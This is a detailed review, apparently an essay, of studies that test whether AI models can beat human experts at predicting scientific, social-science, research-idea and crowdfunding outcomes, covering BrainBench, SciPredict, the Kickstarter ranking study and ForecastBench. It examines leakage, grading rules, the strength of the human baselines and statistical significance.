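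The dates provide better evidence. Luo and colleagues list training cutoffs between July and December 2022 for Llama 2, Galactica and Falcon, before the journal published the abstracts. Mistral's cutoff is unknown. Preprints could still have leaked some results. If they had helped, the earlier pairs should have been easier, because an article from January 2023 is more likely than one from October to have had a preprint before the cutoff. In the three large models they checked, the correlation between publication date and difficulty was between −0.03 and 0.03. This makes substantial leakage less likely, although peer review is slow enough that some of the October articles may also have had preprints in 2022.

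The strongest check is a model whose training data the researchers control. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained GPT-2, a small 2019 model design, only on neuroscience publications from 2002 to 2022. The corpus excluded preprints and the BrainBench abstracts. They also built a new token vocabulary from neuroscience text, which kept more technical terms in one piece. With this vocabulary, the smallest version of the model matched the experts and the largest beat them. Training with GPT-2's usual vocabulary was less effective.

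| Test-taker | Parameters | Accuracy on the human-made pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, all answers | – | 63.4% |
| Experts, top fifth by self-rated expertise | – | 66.2% |
| GPT-2, neuroscience text only | 124 million | 63% |
| GPT-2, neuroscience text only | 774 million | 72% |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 70.5% |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion | 82.5% |
| Average of the 15 main models | 7 to 180 billion | 81.4% |

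The 774-million-parameter model's result is good evidence that a model can beat the average expert on this test without leakage. It led by about 9 percentage points, half the lead of the main models. Their larger lead may come from their size and broader training, but leakage could account for some of it. Phi-3's score is harder to interpret because Microsoft released that model in April 2024, after all the abstracts had appeared.

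### Predicting findings or recognising altered text

The models may also be recognising which abstract was edited, and controlling the training data does not rule this out. The researchers who ran the study wrote the real abstract, while the altered version contains edits they did not make. An editor may leave an awkward phrase or overlook a sentence that fits only the original result. Such traces could affect perplexity even if a reader would not notice them. The instructions to GPT-4 list mistakes from its earlier attempts, including edits that contradicted the conclusion or each other. People checked the final pairs but could remove only the problems they noticed. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) showed that a model can solve some other benchmarks from surface cues, without the ability they are meant to measure.

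Bayes' rule helps to separate the two explanations. Let M be the text that both versions share, R the real finding and R′ the altered one. If the versions are equally long, the model picks the real abstract whenever P(R | M) is greater than P(R′ | M), and

P(R | M) / P(R′ | M) = [P(R) / P(R′)] × [P(M | R) / P(M | R′)].

The first factor on the right is how naturally the real finding reads on its own, relative to the altered one. The second is how much better the rest of the abstract fits the real finding than the altered one. Suppose the altered finding reads twice as naturally, so the first factor is 0.5, but the rest of the abstract fits the real finding four times as well. The product is 2, so the model chooses correctly. The test on altered sentences alone roughly isolates the first factor. Accuracy fell sharply in that test, so much of the models' success must come from the second factor.

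A good fit is not necessarily a scientific prediction, though, because researchers write an abstract's background after they know the result, and they tend to choose background that leads up to it. For example, they may mention a brain region in the first sentence because it turned out to matter. An editor who changes only the findings leaves these hints in place, so the wording of the question leaks information that a researcher still planning the experiment would not have. The experts saw the same hints, but the models may be better at using them.

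Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained GPT-2 models on the same neuroscience papers with the characters in reverse order. On reversed abstracts, these models did as well as models trained on normal text, and the largest beat the experts. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, found errors in this comparison, such as using different token vocabularies for the two directions. They trained 27 new models under stricter conditions and again found no significant difference in accuracy between the two directions. They did not replicate the earlier finding that models trained on reversed text agreed less with human judgments.

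The probability of a whole text is the same whether it is calculated from the beginning or the end, so a model that reads backwards can still detect that the findings don't match the methods. The experiment shows that doing well on BrainBench does not require reading as people do. It doesn't show whether the models detect scientific mismatches or stylistic ones, because traces of editing also survive reversal. Luo, Xu and colleagues describe BrainBench as a test of telling original results from subtly altered ones. This description is more modest than "predicting neuroscience results" and is the one best supported by the evidence.

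A better control for BrainBench would reword the real finding without changing its meaning and pair that version with the altered one. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research proposals, uses a similar control. It compares proposals containing subtle planted flaws with sham edits in a matching style, so that testers can subtract any preference caused by the rewriting itself. If the models still chose the real finding, the evidence that they can predict results would be much stronger. It would help if another group ran the experiment, since Luo and Love co-wrote all the follow-ups described here and did not preregister the original study.

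### What a correct choice is worth

Even if the models can predict findings, choosing between two possible findings is much easier than coming up with one. Someone who knew the answer has already narrowed the question to, say, whether activity in a certain region rises or falls. A scientist planning the experiment would also have to consider that activity might not change, or that the effect might appear in a different region or be too small to matter. Luo and colleagues present the two-way choice as a step toward systems that generate possible results and judge how likely each one is. *SciPredict* (2026) reports less encouraging results for experiments in physics, chemistry and biology.

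The answer key also has a weakness that CASP's does not. BrainBench treats the published result as correct, but Luo and colleagues note that a neuroscience study can be noisy and may fail to replicate. When the altered version is closer to the truth, an expert who rightly doubts the published result loses a point, much as she would if other experts graded her. Using findings that independent laboratories have replicated would reduce this problem.

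### Newer models

The models in the BrainBench studies date from 2019 to 2024, and scores for current models would be hard to compare with theirs. Calculating perplexity requires the probability of every token in a text. Luo and colleagues obtained these probabilities from models with public parameters, but the companies behind the leading commercial models do not release those of their models. A tester could ask such a model which abstract is real, but that would be a different test. Newer models may also have been trained on the 2023 abstracts, so a fair comparison would need new pairs. Luo and colleagues recommend refreshing the benchmark regularly and used GPT-4 partly to make this easier.

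Many current models also reason at length before they answer. Luo and colleagues suspected that step-by-step reasoning would not help in neuroscience, where they think predictions depend on many weak signals and little deduction. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, although its task is to compare research ideas. Reasoning raised Qwen3's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and GPT-5 improved with a larger reasoning budget. The accuracy of Llama 3.1, which was only prompted to reason first, fell from 30.02% to 27.38%. The benefit seems to depend on training a model to reason, and the models originally tested on BrainBench had no such training.

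A newer benchmark also called *BrainBench* (2026), on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.3%, is an unrelated set of commonsense puzzles. *NIBench* (2026) is a closer match. It tests AI agents on neuroimaging, the study of brain scans. One part compares the conclusions that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 draw with those their predecessors draw from the same data. The models also answer without the data, as a control for how much they can infer from the wording of a claim. But this part has only three questions, and it tests how well models interpret results they can see, not how well they predict them.

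## Experiments in physics, chemistry and biology: SciPredict

*SciPredict* tests whether AI models and human experts can predict the result of an experiment from a description of its design. Most of its questions come with no candidate answers, whereas BrainBench offers two complete abstracts to choose from. Researchers at three American universities and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, published the test in April 2026. Its 405 tasks cover 33 sub-fields and come from papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025. Half the tasks are in biology, with a quarter each in physics and chemistry. The 15 models got between 14% and 26% of the answers right, and the experts got about 20%.

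### How a paper becomes a task

Specialists chose papers that reported real experiments, leaving out simulations and pure theory. From each paper they extracted the set-up, the measurements, a question about the outcome and the published answer. They also wrote notes on background knowledge that might help someone predict the outcome. Two further rounds of experts checked that the wording was clear and that the set-up did not give away the answer. The work took 7,380 hours and cost $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 per task. Because the results were already published, the researchers switched off the models' web search.

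One biology task comes from a study of how mice lose a learned fear. On the first day, the mice received three foot shocks in a chamber. On the second, they spent 45 minutes there without shocks. On the third, the experimenters tested how much fear remained. During the second day, the experimenters used light to activate or inhibit dopamine inputs to either the posterior or the anterior part of the basolateral amygdala, a brain region involved in fear and reward. The task is to predict how each of the four interventions changed the loss of fear and the later memory of that loss.

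Activating the posterior inputs made the mice lose their fear faster and remember the lesson better, and inhibiting them impaired both. Activating the anterior inputs increased freezing late in the session and worsened later memory of the lesson, while inhibiting them had no reliable effect. The grading rubric divides this answer into seven statements, and the headline accuracy counts only answers that get all seven right. A neuroscientist who predicted the first six correctly but expected inhibiting the anterior inputs to help, by symmetry with the other results, would be marked wrong. Someone with an independent 90% chance of getting each statement right would get all seven right about 48% of the time.

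Gemini 3 Pro, which was also one of the models tested, checked the free-form answers against the rubrics. The researchers repeated the grading with GPT-5.2 and found no significant difference. Such a grader has some discretion over vague answers, but it cannot change the recorded result it compares them with.

For numerical tasks, specialists set a range of acceptable answers, and some ranges are proportionally much wider than others. For a question about drift in an optical device, the range is 7.2 to 8.8 decibels, which is 10% either side of 8. For another, about how quickly charge rearranges in a light-sensitive electrode, the range is 0.0022 seconds plus or minus 0.002, so the largest acceptable answer is 21 times the smallest.

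### Results by format and field

The table gives accuracy without the background notes.

| Test-taker | Multiple choice (162 tasks) | Free-form (131) | Numerical (112) | All (405) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 26.5% | 22.1% | 8.9% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.2% | 22.4% | 12.8% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.5% | 17.8% | 14.0% | 23.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.0% | 20.1% | 16.1% | 22.6% |
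| GPT-5.2 | 28.8% | 17.3% | 12.5% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 10.9% | 8.6% | 14.7% |

Six of the 15 models scored higher than the experts. Gemini 3 Pro beat the experts by 5 percentage points, or about 20 questions. The standard error of that gap is roughly 3 points, so the lead is suggestive but could be luck. The margins of error on the *SciPredict* leaderboard are narrower because they reflect only how much a model's score varied over three runs of the same questions.

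Nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's lead comes from chemistry, where it scored 26.1% and the experts 8.8%. In biology it led by only 24.5% to 23.2%, and in physics both scored 26%. Every model beat the experts in chemistry, including the small Llama 3.1 8B. Chemistry may be unusually hard for people to predict, or the expert baseline in chemistry may have been weak.

The answer format also makes a large difference. Multiple-choice questions had three or four options. Guessing among four would give 25% accuracy, and the experts barely exceeded that. To separate the effect of the format from the difficulty of the experiments, the researchers rewrote the multiple-choice questions as free-form ones, and accuracy fell for almost every model. A multiple-choice score therefore overstates how well a model could help a scientist who has no list of possible results. On the original free-form questions, the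 experts did about as well as the best models.

### The human baseline

Different experts wrote and answered the questions. Of those who answered, about 74% had doctorates and 18% had master's degrees. By main field, 49% were biologists, 33% chemists and 18% physicists. All the published percentages fit a group of 39 people, which would mean about seven physicists for 100 physics questions. The results contain one expert answer per question, so the baseline is individual judgment, as on BrainBench.

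*SciPredict* describes its matching of experts to questions as fine-grained, with each person working in an area of active research expertise, but its list of who covered what suggests looser matching. The listed specialities include zoology for particle physics and quantum physics, and educational technology for catalysis and polymer chemistry. Some of these people may have had relevant experience that the labels do not show. Still, a comparison with catalysis researchers would be more convincing on catalysis questions, and this matters most in chemistry, where the models' advantage was largest.

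The experts may have had better access to information than the models. One physics task was to predict a statistic that describes fluctuations in the number of protons produced when gold nuclei collide. The task's writer accepted answers from 0.25 to 0.40, a range estimated from pixel positions in a graph. One expert answered 0.4 because an earlier run of the experiment had given about that value. The expert cited particular figures in earlier papers and had evidently consulted them, which the models could not do. In this case the difference favours the experts, and it departs from Meehl's condition that both sides have the same data.

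### Knowing which predictions to trust

Models and experts also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the feasibility of predicting the outcome without running the experiment from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very feasible). If these ratings are informative, accuracy should rise with them. As on BrainBench, this is a looser form of calibration than the one used in forecasting.

Each cell below gives the accuracy at that rating and the number of questions that received it. The models' counts are averages over three runs.

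| Rating | Experts, confidence | Experts, feasibility | GPT-5.2, feasibility | Gemini 3 Pro, feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% of 50 | 3% of 65 | 0% of fewer than 1 | 10% of 15 |
| 2 | 13% of 96 | 6% of 135 | 9% of 64 | 21% of 123 |
| 3 | 17% of 92 | 12% of 49 | 16% of 31 | – |
| 4 | 29% of 147 | 27% of 107 | 23% of 301 | 31% of 142 |
| 5 | 30% of 20 | 76% of 49 | 34% of 9 | 25% of 125 |

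The experts' feasibility ratings separate good predictions from bad ones very well. With the background notes, experts were right on 80% of the questions they gave the top rating. *SciPredict* reports that models, by contrast, stay near 20% accuracy whatever rating they give. This is broadly true of many of them. Qwen 3 235B, for example, gave about 305 questions the top rating and got 17% of those right. GPT-5.2 is an exception, because its accuracy did rise with its ratings. But it rated about three quarters of the questions 4, so its ratings would rarely help a scientist decide which predictions to trust.

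Suppose a laboratory is considering 100 experiments that cost $10,000 each. It can skip an experiment and rely on a prediction instead, but a wrong prediction wastes $30,000 of later work. Two predictors are each right 20 times out of 100. The first is equally confident in all its predictions, so skipping an experiment saves $10,000 but loses an average of 0.8 × $30,000, or $24,000. The laboratory should ignore this predictor. The second marks ten predictions as reliable, and gets eight of those and 12 of the other 90 right. Relying on only those ten saves $100,000 and loses $60,000, so the second predictor produces a net gain of $40,000 even though it is no more accurate overall than the first.

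One reason for caution about the experts' result is that their confidence ratings were much less informative than their feasibility ratings. Accuracy rose only from 12% to 30% as their confidence increased. It is odd that people who could identify predictable questions so well were not much more confident in their answers to them.

The experts also did surprisingly badly on the 200 questions they rated 1 or 2, getting only ten right. Even if only 60 of these were multiple-choice, a smaller share than in the whole test, guessing among four options would have given about 15 correct answers. The wrong options may have been especially tempting, since reviewers wanted them to follow from reasonable but mistaken assumptions. Some questions may also have had more than one correct option, which would make guessing harder.

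Hindsight is another possible explanation. The experts appear to have rated feasibility once, after answering both with and without the notes. Anyone who had learned the results by then would tend to call the questions they had missed unpredictable. *SciPredict* describes no step in which experts saw the results, so this is a conjecture. Collecting the rating before the answer would rule out hindsight.

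The models, too, were more accurate on the questions that experts considered feasible to predict. This suggests that the ratings reflect how predictable the experiments are and not only what the experts know. If so, a laboratory could have a person decide which experiments are predictable and a model predict their results.

### Supplying background knowledge

The background notes raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, with gains ranging from 1.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 5.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experts gained less than a point, or three questions. However, they had already committed to an answer, and the expert in the proton example gave the same answer and nearly identical reasoning the second time.

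Much of the notes' benefit seems to come from picking out the relevant facts for the model. When the researchers tested the models without the notes, every model already knew more than 70% of the facts in them. Removing the familiar facts from the notes still lowered accuracy for nearly all the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 26.9% with the full notes and 23.2% with the shortened ones.

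But the people who selected those facts had read the results, so the notes may contain hints, as BrainBench's abstracts may. For example, one multiple-choice task compares two kinds of capuchin monkey. The correct answer is that white-faced capuchins are less socially tolerant and worse at solving problems than brown ones. The notes mention the brown capuchins' tool use and "notable social tolerance", and describe the white-faced ones as less known for using tools.

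Notes that the models wrote themselves were less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 22.6% to 19.2% and o3-mini's from 19.8% to 15.0%. *SciPredict* concludes that self-generated background usually hurts, but Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 23.1% to 25.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 17.0% to 20.6%. The scores with self-generated notes seem to come from single runs, so small changes are weak evidence that the notes helped or hurt.

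### Why the scores are so much lower than on BrainBench

On BrainBench, the models averaged 81.4% and the experts 63.4%. The models tested in *SciPredict* are mostly newer and more capable, so their lower scores must reflect a harder test. Part of the difference comes from guessing, which scores 50% on BrainBench and almost nothing on a numerical question. Strict grading also lowers the scores. If free-form answers received partial credit for each criterion they met, Gemini 3 Pro's overall score would rise from 25% to about 30%, and the experts' from 20% to about 25%.

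Guessing and grading explain only part of the gap. After the same correction for guessing, with four options instead of two, Gemini 3 Pro's 36.2% on multiple choice corresponds to knowing 15% of the answers, compared with 63% for the models on BrainBench. The remaining difference could come from the subjects, since only 19 of SciPredict's 405 tasks are in neuroscience. It could also come from the text, because BrainBench keeps the original wording and any hints in it, while specialists at Scale rewrote each SciPredict experiment and tried to remove anything that gave away the result. The two tests differ in too many ways to tell how much each factor contributes.

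### Newer models and the cutoff date

As of 24 April 2026, the *SciPredict* leaderboard listed only the 15 models from the paper, the latest dated December 2025. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, are of little use for estimating how later models would do. Their correlation with accuracy on *SciPredict* was 0.46, which could plausibly be due to chance with so few models.

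The researchers chose the date of 31 March 2025 so that the papers would be newer than the models' training data, but this may not have worked for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 date from November and December 2025, and some example tasks use papers from as early as May. The low scores make widespread memorisation unlikely, but 20 remembered answers would be enough to produce a lead as large as Gemini 3 Pro's. As with BrainBench, a fair test of later models would need new tasks.

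## Ranking survey treatments, research ideas and new ventures before results

People who choose between options often need to know only which will do better. A campaign picks one of two messages, a laboratory decides which idea to try first, and an investor decides which company to back. Researchers can test this judgment by pairwise ranking, in which a forecaster reads two descriptions and picks the one she expects to do better. They later score her pick against the measured results. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Pairwise ranking needs no rubric or range of acceptable answers, so it avoids the grading problems of SciPredict, but it counts a narrow win the same as a large one.

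### Survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' answers. The treatment effect is the difference between the average answer of a group that read a text, such as an argument for a carbon tax, and that of a control group that did not. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled 70 such experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. The experimenters had preregistered all 70, meaning that they had filed their plans in advance.

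The team had GPT-4 simulate the participants instead of asking it for the effects directly. Each simulated person had a profile giving age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz. GPT-4 read the profile and the experiment's text, then estimated how that person would answer. If simulated readers of the carbon-tax argument average 58 on a 100-point scale and the simulated control group averages 50, the predicted effect is 8 points. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the measured ones, making them at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

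Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between GPT-4's predictions and the results of experiments that were still unpublished, and so could not have been in its training data. Memory of published results therefore can't explain this accuracy. The correlation was higher than for published experiments, but that doesn't mean GPT-4 predicts unpublished work better, because the two groups contain different experiments.

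*Nature* published the final version in July 2026, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It describes the model's accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts, a slightly weaker claim than in the earlier version. Correlations again stayed high for studies not yet public at the training cutoff. They were also high for leading open-weight models, which other researchers can download and rerun.

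The 469 effects are not independent, because each experiment contributes nearly seven on average and treatments in the same experiment often share a control group. If that group happens to give unusually low answers, all the effects measured against it look too large. Pooling the experiments also lets a model score well by predicting which topics have treatments that change people's answers at all, even if it can't rank the treatments within a topic.

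Megastudies, which try many treatments on the same outcome, test that ranking more directly. The *Nature* version includes 15 of them, with 606 effects, and the correlations there were lower. Sampling error may explain part of the drop. Treatments with the same aim tend to have similar effects, so sampling error accounts for more of the differences between their measured effects. If the standard deviation of the true effects is four times that of the sampling error, a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of √(16/17), or 0.97. If the two are equal, it would reach √(1/2), or 0.71. This limit is the same for the model and for people when they predict the same effects, so their scores can still be compared, and pooled expert forecasts did about as well as GPT-4.

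A separate comparison with experts gave the same result. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had 119 experts forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The experts' pooled forecasts correlated 0.87 with the measured effects and GPT-4's correlated 0.89, which is effectively a tie. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07.

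Later work has tried other kinds of experiments and other ways of training models. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, applied language models to 276 economics field experiments, which record what people do in real settings. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million individual answers from 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training, their strongest model's simulated answers matched the spread of human answers 36% better.

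### Why the order can be right and the sizes wrong

GPT-4 estimated effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley, a researcher in the economics school of the Queensland University of Technology. A correlation cannot detect this kind of error. For predictions p, measured effects y and any positive number b,

corr(a + bp, y) = corr(p, y),

so doubling every prediction, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the correlation unchanged.

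Suppose four messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8. Its predictions correlate perfectly with the results and rank all four messages correctly, but its average squared error is 7.5. Someone who predicted 2.5 points for every message could not rank them, yet her average squared error would be only 1.25.

Whether this exaggeration matters depends on the decision. *Inteligencia artificial y encuestas electorales*, a 2026 article in the Spanish newspaper La Nueva España, points out that such a model could help a party choose between two slogans, but that doubling the size of a shift in opinion would ruin a forecast of who wins a province's last seat. A researcher who planned an experiment around an effect twice its true size would recruit only a quarter of the people needed. Halving the predictions would help if the exaggeration were always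 the same, but only past outcomes can show whether it is. According to taz, human forecasters also overestimated the effects, so people can't simply use their own judgment to correct the model.

### Research ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked which of two AI methods, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training, would score better on a set of benchmarks. Both methods came from the same conference paper, so the same researchers had tested them under the same conditions. Each comparison used at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that did better on most of them. A language model extracted the methods and results, and 16 students checked the test pairs against the papers.

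The prediction system used a search agent, which wrote a query, fetched 15 papers from before June 2024, summarised each one in full and discarded the irrelevant ones, repeating this until it had enough material. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had fine-tuned on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs then predicted the winner. On 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the system was right 77% of the time. With the same search agent but no fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time.

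Wen and colleagues describe the untuned models as no better than random guessing, which may be too harsh. They presented each pair in both orders and counted the model as correct only if it picked the real winner both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, so a score near 50% could come from a model that has some skill but is easily swayed by the order. This rule also made the test harder for the system than for the human experts, who judged each pair once.

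For the human baseline, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics such as reasoning and AI agents. About two thirds had published on their topic. They judged 45 pairs, spending an average of nine minutes on each. Majority votes of the five researchers on each topic were right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%).

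With 45 pairs, the standard error of the system's score is

√(0.644 × 0.356 / 45) = 0.071,

or about 7 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 14 points either side, from 50% to 78%, and the experts' interval runs from 34% to 64%. If the system and the experts made their mistakes independently, the interval for the gap between them runs from 5 points in the experts' favour to 36 in the system's.

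Because the system and the experts judged the same pairs, a sharper test uses only the pairs on which they disagreed. The system was right on seven more of those than the experts were. If they disagreed on nine pairs, the split was eight to one, and two equally good forecasters would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If they disagreed on 17, the split was 12 to 5, and the chance of one at least that uneven rises to 14%. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect about 23 disagreements. Wen and colleagues write that the system won "by a large margin", but the evidence that it is better at all is weak unless the system and the experts mostly agreed.

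The interval for the full test set of 1,585 pairs is much narrower, roughly 75% to 79%. That is strong evidence that the system can predict outcomes in this benchmark, but no experts judged those pairs.

### New ventures

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a preprint led from the University of Michigan, reports a prospective test on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money to proposed products. The researchers chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money and had launched after the training cutoffs of all 19 models in the study. GPT-5 condensed each project's page into an anonymous summary of about 500 words. The models and human participants made predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the researchers deposited the predictions in a public archive before they knew the outcomes.

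Each model compared every project with every other in both orders, which makes 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. The number of wins determined a project's place in the model's ranking. Csaszar and colleagues then compared that ranking with the sums raised, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when one of them is random:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of projects and d is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 0.74, which corresponds to a typical error of about six places. The best human scored 0.45, or about nine places. A random ranking would typically be off by twelve.

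Online, 346 managers each judged three pairs of projects, and their pooled choices gave a ranking with a correlation of 0.19. Three students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme each ranked all 30 projects on paper while on camera. They had worked in fields such as investment banking and venture capital, and their correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45.

### Why 870 comparisons rest on 30 outcomes

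The 870 comparisons present each of 435 pairs in both orders, and the amounts raised by 30 projects determine every answer. Prolo Ring, a finger-worn controller, raised the most, at $481,926. It is therefore the correct answer in all 29 of its pairs, and a forecaster who ranked it last would get all 29 wrong. Some answers also follow from others, because if A raised more than B and B raised more than C, then A raised more than C.

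The mathematics of random rankings shows how much this matters. When a forecaster ranks n projects at random, her pairwise accuracy averages 50% and has a variance of

(2n + 5) / (18n(n − 1)).

For 30 projects, that is a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. The share of correct guesses on m unrelated pairs would have a variance of 1/(4m), which gives the same standard deviation when m is about 60. The 870 comparisons therefore provide about as much evidence against guessing as 60 independent ones. Treating all 870 as independent would make the margin of error nearly four times too small.

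Csaszar and colleagues avoid this mistake by resampling the projects instead of the comparisons. They recalculated the correlations 10,000 times, each time on 30 projects drawn at random with repeats allowed. The gap of 0.29 between Gemini and the best expert had a p-value of 0.063, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The gap of 0.55 between Gemini and the pooled managers had a p-value of 0.001. Gemini was the best of 19 models and the expert was the best of three, and both were identified only once the outcomes were known, so part of each score may be luck.

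A second preregistered round covered 26 other projects. Gemini and the GPT-5 models were again among the strongest, though their correlations were somewhat lower. This makes it less likely that their ranking skill was due to luck. No people took part in that round, so it can't be used to compare the models with experts.

Another measure in Csaszar and colleagues' study depends on even fewer outcomes. It divides the money raised by a forecaster's top five picks by the money raised by the five most successful projects. Two projects raised 78% of the latter amount, so the measure mostly reflects whether a forecaster had both in the top five. The pooled managers scored 85% and the best expert 50%, although the expert's overall ranking was better.

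### When adding human judgment lowers accuracy

Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best expert's gave a correlation of 0.67, worse than Gemini's 0.74 alone. In the survey experiments, by contrast, combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than either alone, as Bickley notes. A formula for averages explains how both can be true. If two standardised forecasts have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the outcome and c with each other, their equally weighted average has a correlation of

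(r₁ + r₂) / √(2(1 + c)).

When two forecasts are equally accurate, their average correlates more strongly with the outcome than either does alone, unless the two are identical. GPT-4 and the pooled human forecasters were close to equally accurate. With correlations of 0.74 and 0.45, the formula gives the reported 0.67 if c is about 0.58, the top of the range that Csaszar and colleagues found between experts and leading models. On that assumption, the expert would have needed a correlation of nearly 0.6 with the outcome for the average to match the model's 0.74.

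Giving the expert less weight would have prevented the loss but gained almost nothing. The expert gets only about 5% of the weight in the combination that best fits these figures, which suggests that the expert noticed little that Gemini had missed. This result comes from only one person and 30 outcomes. Csaszar and colleagues also combined only finished rankings, and an expert who could read and question the model's analysis might contribute more.

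### Leakage in the three studies

The venture study has the strongest protection against leakage through training data, because the final sums did not exist when the models were trained. But GPT-5 wrote the summaries from public project pages that showed the sums raised so far. It was instructed to leave out pledges and the number of backers, but it might still have described a visibly succeeding project slightly more confidently. Writing the summaries from pages with the figures blacked out would remove this doubt. The managers could in theory have looked the projects up, though searches based on the summaries rarely found them.

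For the research ideas, the dates and a restricted literature search limit what the system could have read about the outcome. The descriptions are a bigger concern because a language model wrote them from papers that contained the results, although it was told to leave the results out. As with BrainBench's abstracts, authors who know their method worked may describe it differently, and fine-tuning on 6,000 such pairs could teach a system to recognise the difference.

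Wen and colleagues checked for shortcuts of this kind. They tested the system on pairs in which the older idea had won, because papers usually report that the new method beats the old one, and accuracy was about the same. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead the system. The researchers then had a language model propose other features that might reveal the winner, such as greater specialisation, and kept 289. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where a feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it did not. So no single feature explains the system's success, although a combination might, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

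They also tested the system on 33 pairs from a study of unpublished ideas. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea, and the system had to predict whether it beat an existing method. The system was right on 21 pairs (63.6%). It could not have memorised the results, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. The descriptions again came from write-ups that included the results. Always choosing the existing method might also have scored well if most of the new ideas failed.

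The survey experiments have the most convincing check, since GPT-4 did just as well on studies that had not appeared by its training cutoff. It read the same texts as the participants, which the experimenters wrote before they had any results.

### How strong the human baselines were

The five specialists who voted on every pair in the research-idea study did no better than guessing, although theirs looks like the strongest human baseline among these studies. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins. Wen and colleagues report 60% as a ceiling for human performance, which they calculated by picking the best expert in each topic after seeing the results. But with nine pairs per topic, the best of five coin-tossers would average about 69%. The experts may have shared some mistaken intuitions about these pairs, which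 Wen and colleagues call a challenging subset. The paper reports that people are often misled when the more mathematical idea is the worse one.

Researchers also seldom learn how the ideas they passed over would have turned out, so they only partly meet Kahneman and Klein's condition of long practice with feedback. This makes the experts' poor result less surprising than it would seem from their publication records.

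The venture study's baseline is weaker. Its three experts had relevant careers but no known record of picking successful crowdfunding projects, and they worked separately. Each manager saw only six projects. The managers' information sheet offered bonuses for accuracy but defined accuracy as agreement with "the collective wisdom of the crowd". A manager who took this literally would have tried to guess what other participants would choose.

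The people in the survey studies showed skill at predicting results. The pooled predictions of the 119 experts in the study by Lippert and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.87, and pooled experts matched GPT-4 on the megastudies. Beating these human baselines would be most impressive, but the models only equalled them.

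## AI systems and superforecasters on ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, who qualified by making accurate forecasts. This is a higher standard than in the ranking studies, where managers and researchers were treated as experts because of their careers. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. However, their forecasts date from July 2024 and cover different questions from those the AI systems answered, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment.

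The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results from it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on 19 November after conversations with people at the institute, still cites the July announcement.

### How the benchmark works

Every two weeks ForecastBench releases 500 yes-or-no questions, and forecasters answer each with a probability. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public statistics such as share prices, inflation figures and counts of political violence. One example, from Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, is whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than in an average 30 days over the year to late September. Forecasters see the current value of the statistic and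 can be asked to forecast the same question for up to eight dates.

The other half are market questions, which come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One example is whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties between June and September 2025. On the main leaderboard, forecasters see the platform's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due. "Market price" here covers both betting odds and the crowd estimates of platforms without betting.

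The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about novel events. On dataset questions, it helps to look up a lot of data and work out how often similar things have happened, which language models do well.

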